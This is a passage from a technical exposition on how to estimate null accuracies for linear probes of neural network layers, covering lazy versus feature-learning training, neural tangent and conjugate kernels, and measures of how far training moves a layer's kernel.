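$N$ should be compared with the number of directions the probe effectively learns, which a penalty can make much smaller than $P$. In the example, the penalty of 0.93 that worked well for the sign label at infinite width reduces that number from 1,000 to about 230.

1. Compute the infinite-width kernel matrix on the probe's $P$ examples and choose the penalty $\delta$ by validation. If $s_i$ are the matrix's eigenvalues, the effective number of learned directions is approximately $z=\sum_i s_i/(s_i+\delta)$. With no penalty, it is $P$.
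2. If $N$ is at least a hundred times $z$, and the depth is a tiny fraction of the width, use the closed form, which means kernel regression with the infinite-width kernel. Ten times $z$ is enough for a property that the kernel learns almost completely.
3. Otherwise, draw random networks with the real width, depth and architecture. Fit a probe to each one, with the same examples and the same method of choosing the penalty as for the trained network, and report the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies.
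4. If $P$ is close to $N$, refit the probes on half the examples. If accuracy goes up, the penalty is too weak.

The threshold of a hundred is cautious, but many real probes fall far short of it. A layer of 4,096 neurons would meet it only if the probe learned no more than about 40 directions. For most language models, then, the null accuracy should be estimated from random draws, and the kernel should be used to explain why that accuracy is high or low and how it should change with the property and the sample size.

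Twenty draws of the weights give the standard deviation to within about 16% of its value, if the accuracies are roughly normal. This standard deviation reflects only the randomness of the weights. If every draw uses the same 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 88% also has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of test set, and more draws won't reduce it.

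## When training leaves the kernel unchanged

A wide network can learn its own task while a probe's accuracy stays near its null value, because lazy training barely changes the conjugate kernel. Training is lazy when a linear approximation describes it well.

### Training a linear approximation

Let $f(x;w)$ be a network's output on input $x$ with weights $w$, and let $w_0$ be the initial weights. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately

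$$\bar f(x;w)=f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This approximation is linear in the weights, though not in the input. Its features are the gradients at initialization, so training it on squared error is regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Every network follows its linear approximation for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training.

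Scaling up a model's output can keep its kernel nearly unchanged during training, because the weights then need to move less to reach the target. Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ has output $\alpha(w^2-1)$, the weight starts at 1, and the target is 1. If $\alpha=1$, the weight has to reach 1.414, which raises the slope of the output with respect to $w$ by 41%, so a linear approximation around the starting weight is poor. If $\alpha=100$, the weight only has to reach about 1.005, and the slope rises by 0.5%.

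For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues' criterion is that the following ratio is much smaller than 1:

$$\frac{(\text{initial distance to the target})\times(\text{second derivative})}{(\text{first derivative})^2}.$$

In the example it equals $0.5/\alpha$. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that if a smooth model's output starts at zero and we multiply it by a large $\alpha$, then over any fixed training time the weights move by order $1/\alpha$, and the outputs stay within order $1/\alpha$ of the linear approximation's. So a network doesn't have to be wide to train lazily. For strongly convex losses such as squared error, they also prove bounds that hold however long training lasts. Cross-entropy isn't strongly convex, so for most classifiers only the fixed-time bound applies, and its constants can grow exponentially with the training time.

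Width can play the part of $\alpha$ without anyone choosing it. For a two-layer network with $N$ neurons whose summed output we multiply by $a(N)$, the average of the ratio above is at most of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt N}+\frac1{N\,a(N)}.$$

With the usual multiplier of $1/\sqrt N$, both terms vanish as the network gets wider, and training becomes lazy. With a multiplier of $1/N$, the second term stays constant and the neurons can keep moving, which is the mean-field limit. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight quadruples the output, so larger initial weights also make training lazier as long as the initial output stays bounded.

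Either kind of training can reach a low training loss. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on data generated by a three-neuron network. With small initial weights, training recovered the directions of those three neurons. Training loss also came close to zero with large initial weights, but the weights hardly moved and training didn't recover the directions. In a 100-dimensional version, larger initial weights led to higher test error.

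Jacot and colleagues' result covers infinitely wide networks of any depth. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite later work, including a 2019 paper by Jaehoon Lee and others, for bounds on the convergence to kernel regression at each input.

### A new readout gains nothing from lazy training

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that in the NTK limit, training changes each activation by order $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the network's width. After any fixed number of training steps, the conjugate kernel of the last hidden layer, which they call the "feature kernel", converges to its initial value as $N$ grows.

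Yang and Hu apply this to transfer learning, where a researcher discards a pretrained network's readout and fits a new linear one to the frozen activations. This is the same procedure as linear probing, so if the kernel is the same as at initialization, pretraining has no effect on the outcome. They state that this also holds when the new readout is a deep network, so a nonlinear probe would not help, and even when fine-tuning adjusts the whole network.

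Yang and Hu study fully connected networks of width $N$ in which the multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of each layer's initial weights, and the learning rate all scale as powers of $N$. They exclude unstable scalings, where activations or outputs grow without bound, and trivial ones, where the output never changes. For any other scaling, the exponents combine into one number $r\ge0$, and training changes the last layer's activations by order $N^{-r}$.

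| Scaling | Learning rate | Change in an activation | Behaviour at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PyTorch default) | Constant | – | Unstable |
| Standard (PyTorch default) | Proportional to $1/N$ | $1/\sqrt N$ | Kernel |
| NTK | Constant | $1/\sqrt N$ | Kernel |
| Maximal update | Constant | Order 1 | Feature learning |

If $r=0$, the activations and the feature kernel can both change at infinite width. If $r>0$, the kernel stays fixed and the outputs follow gradient descent with that kernel. Every stable, nontrivial scaling gives exactly one of these behaviors. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update scaling, which lets every layer's weights change as much as possible without diverging.

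In principle, a scaling could let training change the activations only by a rotation, which a linear probe can't detect. Yang and Hu's theorem rules this out by showing that any scaling that lets the activations change also lets the kernel change. The guarantee is weak, as they acknowledge, because their definition only requires that *some* training run changes the kernel. It doesn't imply that training on a given task will make a given property easier to decode.

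The classification assumes tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU, plain stochastic gradient descent, and a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. It fails for purely linear networks. Training only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer produces both feature learning and kernel behaviour. The classification also describes the infinite-width limit, so a standard network of ordinary width can still learn features, and we have to measure how far a particular network is from lazy training.

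### The Word2Vec test

Yang and Hu tested the difference on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours in a sentence. Their network had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, which let them train the infinitely wide version exactly. They scored the word vectors on analogies such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?", taking as the answer the word whose vector has the largest inner product with man − woman + queen.

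The table gives the share of correct answers after training on text8, the first 100 million characters of a cleaned Wikipedia dump, and on fil9, a larger part of the same dump.

| Network | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning, width 256 | 41.6% | 54.2% |
| Feature learning, width 1,024 | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Feature learning, infinite width | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| NTK limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros follow from the theory. Each word enters the network as a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so the initial hidden vectors of different words are independent and random. In the NTK limit, they remain independent and random after training, so the network picks its answer at random from the 71,288 remaining words of text8's vocabulary.

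A score of zero is an extreme case, though, because these inputs carry no information about which words are alike. The initial kernel therefore carries none either, and lazy training preserves it. If the inputs were photographs or trained embeddings, the initial kernel would already separate some of the classes, and a lazily trained network would keep the untrained network's probe accuracy, which may be high.

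Yang and Hu's second experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After pretraining, a network saw one example each of five new characters and had to classify further examples, so guessing would score 20%. This experiment, unlike the first, kept the pretrained readout, through which networks in the kernel limit could benefit from pretraining. The infinitely wide linear network scored 66.4% with feature learning and 41.7% in the kernel limit. A ReLU network in the NTK limit scored 47.8%, so adding a nonlinearity improved accuracy less than learning features did.

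### How the output can change while the kernel doesn't

A network can learn a task while its activations stay almost the same, because tiny changes in each neuron add up in the output.

Take one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with activations $h_j(x)$ and the output

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N v_j\,h_j(x),$$

where the $v_j$ are standard normal. To keep things simple, hold the $v_j$ fixed, train only the first layer, and take one gradient step that should raise the output on a single input $x$ by 1. The gradient of the output with respect to $h_j$ is $v_j/\sqrt N$. If the input has mean square 1, the step therefore changes each active neuron by $s\,v_j/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the same for all of them. A neuron with a positive readout weight goes up and one with a negative weight goes down, so every neuron pushes the output the same way:

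$$\Delta f=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{\text{active}}v_j\cdot\frac{s\,v_j}{\sqrt N}=\frac sN\sum_{\text{active}}v_j^2\approx\frac s2 .$$

About half of the neurons are active, so $s=2$ is enough at any width. By contrast, the kernel entry $\Phi(x,x)$ is the average of $h_j^2$, so to first order it changes by the average of $2h_j\,\Delta h_j$. Each term carries the sign of $v_j$, which is unrelated to $h_j$, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

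| Neurons | Typical change in an active neuron | Length of the whole layer's change | Change in output | Typical change in $\Phi(x,x)$, initially 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.00035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.0000035 |

The kernel changes by order $1/N$ here. Yang and Hu use a looser bound of $1/\sqrt N$, which ignores the cancellation but is enough to prove that the kernel stops changing in the limit. The vector of all activations moves by the same distance at every width (third column).

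### Why a lazy network can beat a readout of its initial features

If the features hardly change, it's tempting to conclude that a lazy network can do no better than a readout of its random layers. That doesn't follow, because the network learns with the NTK, and the NTK includes the earlier weights. With squared loss and training to convergence, the output of an infinitely wide network is, in Jacot and colleagues' result as St-Arnaud and colleagues restate it,

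$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $f_0$ is the random output at the start. The NTK follows a recursion much like the one for the conjugate kernel. Without biases, it starts from $\Theta^{(0)}=K^{(0)}$ and continues with

$$\Theta^{(l)}(x,x')=K^{(l)}(x,x')+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\varphi'(u)\varphi'(v)\big]\,\Theta^{(l-1)}(x,x'),$$

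where $u$ and $v$ are the same pair of normal variables as before and $\varphi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The first term is the readout's share. The second passes along the share of all the earlier weights, reduced according to how often a neuron responds to both inputs.

For one ReLU layer with He initialization, the recursion gives the NTK as $\Theta(r)=c(r)+r\,c'(r)$, where $c$ is the correlation map and $c'$ is its slope. This formula multiplies the degree-$n$ term in the power series of $c$ by $n+1$, so the NTK gives relatively more weight to intricate patterns. In the four-corner network, the signal for the first coordinate doubles from 1 to 2, while the signal for agreement rises from 0.36 to 1.36.

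More weight on intricate patterns can be a disadvantage. In the 100-dimension case with 1,000 examples and no penalty, a quadratic pattern has a learnability of 0.12 under the NTK and 0.15 under the conjugate kernel. The value is lower under the NTK because that kernel puts more of the fixed total on patterns of higher degree, which 1,000 examples are far too few to learn.

The larger advantage appears at finite width. A readout fits only $N$ weights, while the linear approximation of the whole network fits one for every parameter, or 101 per neuron in the example.

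Suppose we want to predict a quadratic property from 10,000 examples. We draw 1,000 random ReLU neurons, add a copy of each with the same input weights and the opposite readout weight, and multiply the output by a large $\alpha$. Each pair cancels, so the output starts at zero, and the large $\alpha$ makes training lazy, meaning the weights barely move. Chizat and colleagues' theorem requires a smooth model, but ReLU's kink should matter little when the movements are this small.

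A readout of the untrained layer has 1,000 directions, because twins have identical activations. The finite-width formula gives it an error of 94% of the property's variance. The lazily trained network learns with the NTK. If that kernel is close to its infinite-width limit, the learning-curve formula gives an error of about 9%. So the lazy network learns the property well, although its activations are almost identical to those of the random layer, where the readout failed.

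### Can a probe recover what a lazy network learned?

This lazy network's output is a weighted sum of its last layer's activations, so a probe with the network's own readout weights would reproduce the trained output exactly, including its 9% error. Yet by Yang and Hu's argument, a probe on this network should do no better than one on its untrained copy. The remaining question is whether a fitted probe would find the readout weights.

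The answer depends on whether the width exceeds the number of probe examples. The following is a derivation from the formulas above, not an experimental result.

Start with many more examples than neurons. Let $w^*$ be the network's own readout weights and $E$ the network's squared error on the probe's examples. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus the penalty, so its total can't exceed the total for $w^*$. Dividing by the number of examples $P$ gives

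$$\text{probe's error on its own examples}\ \le\ E+\frac{\lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2}{P},$$

where $\lambda$ here is the original ridge penalty on the probe's weights. With a weak penalty and $P$ well above $N$, the last term is negligible, and the probe has too few weights to overfit badly. In the twin network, a probe with no penalty and 10,000 fresh examples has 2,000 neurons to work with. The factor $P/(P-N)$ from the finite-width formula is then 1.25, so the probe's error is at most about 12%. On the untrained copy it was 94%.

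Increasing $\alpha$ makes the kernel's change as small as we like, but the 12% stays the same. The trained twins differ only slightly, and those differences contain the learned property. Without a penalty, the probe can amplify them by putting large weights of opposite sign on the two twins, as the network's own readout does.

Suppose the width goes to infinity first, while the number of examples and the penalty, measured on the kernel's scale as $\delta=\lambda/N$, stay fixed. The probe's prediction on a new input depends on finitely many kernel entries, namely those between pairs of fitted examples and those between the new input and the fitted examples. In the NTK limit these entries converge to their initial values, so the prediction converges to that of the null model. This holds for every label, including the one the network was trained on, and even without a penalty if the initial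 kernel matrix is invertible.

The inequality shows where the first case ends and the second begins. In the NTK scaling, $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ is close to 1, so the extra term is about $\delta N/P$. With $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 examples, it is 0.001 for 1,000 neurons. For a million neurons it is 1, which equals the variance of a ±1 label, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything. If training is lazy because of a large output factor, the term grows to about $\alpha^2\delta N/P$, and the penalty has to be weaker still. Rounding errors set another limit because the probe amplifies very small differences.

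Some published probes are closer to the first case, such as a lightly penalized probe with 100,000 examples on 4,096 neurons. Others are closer to the second, such as one with 1,000 examples. A last-layer probe for the trained label can therefore be more accurate than the null model predicts even when training was lazy, so such a result alone doesn't show that the kernel changed.

The argument applies only to probes of the last layer, because the output is not in general a weighted sum of an earlier layer's activations. The probe must also predict the label the network was trained on or one closely related to it. If the network has several outputs, the argument holds for any weighted sum of them. It gives no reason to expect more than the null accuracy for a property unrelated to the training task.

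### Does the last layer really stay still?

St-Arnaud and colleagues object to describing lazy networks as having fixed features. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of text8 and measured how far the last hidden layer moved from its initial values, averaged over inputs.

| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole layer's change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in one neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

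They conclude that individual neurons stay close to where they started but the layer as a whole does not. That agrees in part with the calculation for one gradient step, where the whole layer moved by 1.4 at every width. In lazy training, however, the whole layer's change should level off as the width grows, and the change in each neuron should shrink. Both of their measures rose. The layer change's direct contribution to the conjugate kernel, which is its square divided by the width, also rose, from about 0.002 to 0.004. Either these networks were not yet close to the lazy limit or something besides width effectively differed between the runs, and two widths are too few to tell which.

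Their theoretical result is easier to reconcile with Yang and Hu's. St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that in the limit the inner product $h(x)^\top h(x')$ changes during training with probability 1. This inner product is a sum over neurons, while Yang and Hu's kernel is the average. If the average changes by order $1/N$, the sum changes by order 1, so both statements can be true. The average determines how a probe with a fixed number of examples behaves, because the sum grows in proportion to $N$, which makes a change of order 1 negligible. The change in the sum affects a probe only when the number of examples grows with the width, as in the derivation above.

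They also write that Yang and Hu's theory and experiments rely on networks without nonlinearities. This is true of the Word2Vec network, but the classification theorem assumes tanh or smoothed ReLU and doesn't hold for linear networks.

St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that the Word2Vec setting is special. They point out that with ReLU and a second hidden layer, the activations for different words are correlated before training. But that correlation is the same for every pair of distinct words, so adding random layers would not by itself make the analogies work.

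### Is the lack of feature learning why NTK models do badly?

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes the usual explanation for why models built on the NTK have often performed worse than ordinary networks, which is that they can't learn features. He argues that an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature that training could have produced, so the readout only has to raise the weights on neurons that happen to compute something useful and lower the rest. He proves that for any small change in the distribution of the features, some change in the readout has the same effect on the output, provided the distribution of the initial weights covers all possible values and has a smooth density.

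The theorem covers which functions an infinite readout of a random layer can express, but it doesn't limit how large the readout weights must be or how many examples it takes to find them. A probe with a limited number of examples may therefore be unable to find the right readout even if it exists, as in the earlier example of parity. Without this limitation, a readout of a random layer could match anything a trained network does, which would be a problem for the null model.

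Sernau also ran what he calls a "cursory" experiment. He trained a six-layer transformer on web text and replaced its MLPs, the blocks between the attention layers, with several alternatives of the same width.

- A standard NTK model did worse than an ordinary MLP whose first weight matrix was frozen. Neither block could learn features, so something else must explain the gap between them.
- An NTK model modified to imitate Adam, an optimizer with momentum and adaptive step sizes, closely tracked the frozen MLP. Sernau concludes that at least part of the weakness comes from modelling plain gradient descent.

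The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that features are dispensable. The modified model caught up with the frozen MLP, and Sernau leaves to future work whether it converges with the fully trained one at larger widths. Only the MLPs' first matrices were frozen, so the rest of the transformer could still learn what to feed into them.

His NTK also differs from the usual one. Because the features hardly change in the limit, he freezes them and trains only the last layer, arguing that this loses nothing. The kernel of such a model is the conjugate kernel, which lacks the second term of the NTK recursion, the one that accounts for the earlier weights. In the twin network, adding that term cut the error from 94% to about 9%, so part of the weakness he measured could come from its absence.

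Unlike lazy training, freezing the features keeps the activations identical before and after training. A probe's accuracy therefore equals its null accuracy exactly for every label, however many examples the probe is trained on and however well the model performs.

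## Judging how far training has moved a given network

Few networks in practical use are perfectly lazy, and training seldom erases the initial kernel completely. How well the untrained kernel still describes a particular network depends on the training set-up. A researcher who knows the set-up can guess roughly how far the activations moved, and one who also has the initial weights can measure it.

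### What makes training lazier

Large output factors and large initial weights both make training lazy, as the previous section explained, and the effect of the weights grows with depth. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^q$. Chizat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying the output factor by $c^q$, so making the weights of a 12-layer network 10% larger is equivalent to about tripling its output factor.

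A network with small initial weights can still train lazily if one layer's weights are much larger than another's. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings of this effect and solves the training of two-layer linear networks exactly. A network with one neuron illustrates the effect. Its output is $a\,b\,x$, where $b$ is the input weight and $a$ the readout weight, and the target is $x$. Gradient descent with small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is proportional to $a^2+b^2$.

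| Initial $a$ | Initial $b$ | Growth of the NTK | Growth of the activation $bx$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.01 | 3 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2% | 33-fold |

In the last row the NTK hardly changes, so training is lazy, but the activation grows enormously. If the neuron had several inputs, its weights would also turn from a random direction to the one the task needs. A nearly constant NTK therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly constant conjugate kernel, which is the kernel that matters for a probe. The discrepancy disappears in very wide networks with the usual initialization, because the random part of the activations is then much larger than the learned part.

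Longer training gives the weights more time to move. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues' bound on the gap between a network and its linear approximation grows with the square of the number of steps, so training ten times longer requires an output factor a hundred times larger for the same guarantee. Activations can also keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy levelled off quickly, but the arrangement of the classes in activation space went through at least four stages.

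Greater width makes training lazier only under some parametrizations. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks of increasing width $N$ to imitate a three-neuron network with 100 inputs. Test error rose with width when they multiplied the summed output by $1/\sqrt N$, but stayed close to zero when they multiplied it by $1/N$. Scaling also matters for Bayesian networks, whose weights are drawn from a posterior distribution instead of trained by gradient descent. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), the loss has to be multiplied by a factor proportional to the width, because otherwise the prior overwhelms the data and the task has no effect on the kernel.

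When the parametrization does allow feature learning, the trained network's kernel approaches a limit that depends on the training data and labels as width grows. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) computes this limit for two-layer ReLU networks and finds that it predicts the behaviour of real networks with 20,000 neurons well. Large width alone is therefore not evidence that the untrained kernel still applies.

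### Lazier convolutional networks are less accurate

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether ordinary image networks are lazy. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, multiplying the network's output by factors from 1, the standard setting, to 10 million. Test accuracy fell substantially as the factor grew and then reached a plateau, which suggests that the standard network was far from lazy.

They then widened VGG-11 and ResNet-18 seven- to eightfold and trained them both ways. For comparison, they list the published accuracy of a linear method that uses random features.

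| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |

Feature learning doesn't explain the whole 28-point gap for VGG-11, because the lazy networks didn't fit their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a poorly conditioned optimization problem. They also mention a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%. The random features did better than any of the lazy networks, so poor results from lazy training don't imply that untrained features are poor.

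George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, directly measured how far training moved a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tracked the share of ReLU neurons that kept their initial on-or-off state, and the similarity of the NTK and of the last layer's kernel to their initial values. All three measures stayed near 1 throughout training with an output factor of 100, but fell steadily in standard training.

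### The first correction at finite width

A network in the NTK parametrization is only exactly lazy at infinite width. At finite width, training adds a small term to the kernel that depends on the labels. Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, calculate this term for Bayesian networks. Its simplest form is for a deep linear network that fits its training labels exactly. If all hidden layers have width $N$, all weight variances are scaled to 1 and there are $C$ outputs, the average conjugate kernel of layer $l$ on the training examples is

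$$\Phi^{(l)}\approx G_x+\frac{l\,C}{N}\,(G_y-G_x).$$

The matrix $G_x$ holds the inner products of the inputs, divided by their dimension, and $G_y$ holds the inner products of the labels, divided by $C$. The kernel therefore moves from the inputs' similarities towards the labels' similarities, by an amount proportional to depth and inversely proportional to width. With one output and 768 neurons per layer, the twelfth layer's kernel is 98.4% $G_x$ and 1.6% $G_y$.

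If the layers have different widths, $l/N$ becomes the sum of $1/N$ over the layers so far, so a narrow layer adds a large term that stays in the sum for every later layer. Suppose a network has ten outputs and 1,000 neurons in every layer except one, which has 50. Each wide layer adds 1 percentage point to the share of the labels, and the narrow one adds 20.

A tiny change in the kernel's entries can matter because it is concentrated in one pattern. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, all eigenvalues of $G_x$ are about 1. For a single ±1 label, $G_y$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals the number of training examples $P$. In the third layer of a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, the labels' share is 0.03%, but the eigenvalue of the label pattern rises by 3% with 100 examples and by 30% with 1,000. The formula assumes that $P$ is small compared with the width and is unreliable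 otherwise.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues conjecture a similar formula for any Bayesian network with a linear readout and a well-defined infinite-width limit. It matches their simulations of linear networks closely, but those of deep nonlinear networks only qualitatively. These results don't directly cover gradient descent. The fixed-$P$ expansion also no longer applies when the number of examples, $P$, grows in proportion to the width. In this regime, Lauditi and colleagues describe the result of Li and Sompolinsky (2021) and later work as a rescaled kernel. Rescaling alone would change only a probe's effective penalty.

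The label term may not improve accuracy much either. *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression* (Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, 2022) compares deep linear networks in which every layer learns with networks in which only the readout does. As width grows, the test error of both kinds of network approaches that of plain linear regression. The leading correction is proportional to $P$ times the sum of $1/N$ over the hidden layers, and it is the same for both. The advantage of learned features appears only in the next, smaller correction. The difference is large in narrow networks. If the narrowest layer is narrower than the input, only the random network has the error peak described earlier.

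These results are for linear targets and unstructured data, and come from a nonrigorous method checked against simulations. They concern the task the network was trained on, so they provide little evidence about other properties a probe might be trained to predict.

### What one gradient step can do

The learning rate alone can determine whether a trained layer outperforms every fixed kernel. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) prove this in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, using a set-up nearly the same as linear probing. They start with a random hidden layer of $N$ neurons and random readout weights, and take one gradient step on the hidden layer only. They then discard the readout and fit a new one by ridge regression on fresh examples.

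The inputs are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, and the label is a function of a single direction, $f_*(\beta\cdot x)$, plus noise. When $d$, the width and the number of examples $n$ grow in proportion, a ridge readout of the untrained layer can't beat the best linear model on the raw inputs. Neither can regression with the initial NTK or with any smooth kernel that depends only on the inputs' inner products or distances.

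How much error this leaves depends on the label. The best linear model fails to explain 8.6% of the label's variance if $f_*$ is the error function erf, an S-shaped curve, and 27% if $f_*$ is a ReLU with its mean subtracted.

Ba and colleagues show that the gradient step is almost the same for every neuron. It changes the input weights $w_j$ of neuron $j$ to approximately

$$w_j+\eta\,\mu\,a_j\,v,\qquad v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i ,$$

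where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_j$ is the neuron's readout weight and $\mu$ is a constant that depends on the nonlinearity. The vector $v$ is an average of the inputs weighted by their labels, so it points roughly along $\beta$. All neurons move along the same line, by different amounts and in either direction.

If the learning rate stays fixed as the network grows, each neuron moves very little. The weights $w_j$ have length about 1 and $a_j$ is typically $1/\sqrt N$, so with 1,000 neurons and $\eta=1$ the movement is on the order of 3%. Because the movements share a direction, they make the linear part of the label stand out more in the layer as a whole. Ba and colleagues prove that the new readout has lower error than one fitted to the untrained layer. This holds even when the network was trained on few examples, unless the label or the nonlinearity has no linear component. The improvement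 shrinks to zero as the layer becomes wide relative to the input dimension.

After such a small step, the readout still can't do better than the best linear model. For odd nonlinearities such as tanh, Ba and colleagues prove that ridge regression on the new activations has the same error as regression on linear functions of the inputs with independent noise added. The noise replaces the nonlinear part of the activations, so the readout can't learn the nonlinear part of the label.

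With a learning rate proportional to $\sqrt N$, each neuron instead moves by an amount comparable to its initial length, as in the maximal update scaling. If the label and the nonlinearity are both erf, the error falls in proportion to $d/n$, so with enough examples per dimension it drops below 8.6%, the lower bound for any fixed kernel.

Averaging over neurons explains how. On an input with $\beta\cdot x=z$, a neuron that has moved by $\sqrt3$ along $\beta$ receives $\sqrt3\,z$ plus a random amount $\xi$ with variance 1 from its initial weights. The average activation of many such neurons is

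$$\mathbb E_\xi\big[\mathrm{erf}(\sqrt3\,z+\xi)\big]=\mathrm{erf}(z),$$

which is exactly the label. The readout weights vary at random, so some neurons will have moved by about the right amount, and the new readout can select them.

One large step isn't always enough. Ba and colleagues also prove that such a step helps when the label and the nonlinearity are both tanh, but their result covers only pairs for which an average like the one above comes close to the label. Other pairs probably need more steps.

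### When training makes a property harder to read

Ba and colleagues' readout predicts the label the network was trained on. Training can instead make a different property harder to predict, because strengthening some directions can weaken or eliminate others.

Lauditi and colleagues work this out for an infinitely wide two-layer linear network. The network first learns a source task, predicting $\beta_s\cdot x$, from plentiful data. A new readout then learns a target task, $\beta_t\cdot x$, from $P$ examples, with the features frozen. The inputs have $D$ independent dimensions, and the target's variance is 1. The alignment of the two tasks, $\alpha$, is the cosine of the angle between $\beta_s$ and $\beta_t$.

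Moderate pretraining adds one strong direction to the kernel and leaves the rest in place:

$$k(x,x')\propto x\cdot x'+\frac{\chi}{D}\,(\beta_s\cdot x)(\beta_s\cdot x').$$

The strength $\chi$ grows with the amount of feature learning. For $P<D$, their formula for the error of the new readout simplifies to

$$E=\left(1-\frac PD\right)\left[1-\alpha^2\left(1-\frac1{(1+\chi P/D)^2}\right)\right].$$

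Without pretraining, $\chi=0$ and the error is $1-P/D$. The bracket is never above 1, so pretraining of this kind can't hurt.

Extreme pretraining, or pretraining from very small initial weights, leaves only the source direction. Every neuron then computes a multiple of $\beta_s\cdot x$, so the layer carries a single number about the input. For alignment $\alpha$, the best prediction from that number explains $\alpha^2$ of the target's variance, so the error is $1-\alpha^2$. The error is 0.19 at an alignment of 0.9 and 0.91 at an alignment of 0.3. More probe examples don't reduce this error because the layer no longer contains the missing information.

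The table compares the cases, with $\chi=4$ as the moderate one.

| $P/D$ | No pretraining | Moderate, $\alpha=0.9$ | Extreme, $\alpha=0.9$ | Moderate, $\alpha=0.3$ | Extreme, $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

A probe on an extremely pretrained network outperforms one on the untrained network only while $P/D$, the ratio of examples to dimensions, is below $\alpha^2$, the square of the alignment. In 100 dimensions, the probe on the untrained network does better after 81 examples if the alignment is 0.9, and after 9 if it is 0.3.

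Limited source data increase the error, because the network learns a noisy version of the source direction. If the network has half as many source examples as dimensions, and the noise is unrelated to the target, the error after extreme pretraining is $1-\alpha^2/2$. For an alignment of 0.9, that is about 0.60 instead of 0.19.

The collapse to a single direction is an idealization, but Chou and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with different amounts of feature learning, then fitted linear probes to the last layer to predict the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy rose with more feature learning up to a point, then dropped sharply. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't drop, so measuring it alone would have missed the loss.

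A trained network may have a low probe score because training left the activations unchanged, or because it changed them a great deal and discarded the property. Measuring how much the kernel changed during training can distinguish these cases.

### Measuring the change

The measurement compares the Gram matrix of the probed layer's conjugate kernel before training, $G_0$, with the one after training, $G_T$, on the same inputs. The simplest measure is the relative change,

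$$\frac{\lVert G_T-G_0\rVert}{\lVert G_0\rVert},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This measure counts a change of scale as movement. If training merely doubles the kernel, the relative change is 100%, although a probe with a tuned penalty would perform exactly as before.

Kernel alignment ignores scale. It is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long vectors:

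$$A(G_0,G_T)=\frac{\sum_{ij}(G_0)_{ij}(G_T)_{ij}}{\lVert G_0\rVert\,\lVert G_T\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the matrices are proportional. Centred kernel alignment first subtracts each neuron's mean activation over the inputs. Replacing $G_T$ with $yy^\top$, the matrix of label products, gives the initial kernel's alignment with the labelled property. Replacing $G_0$ instead gives the trained kernel's alignment with that property.

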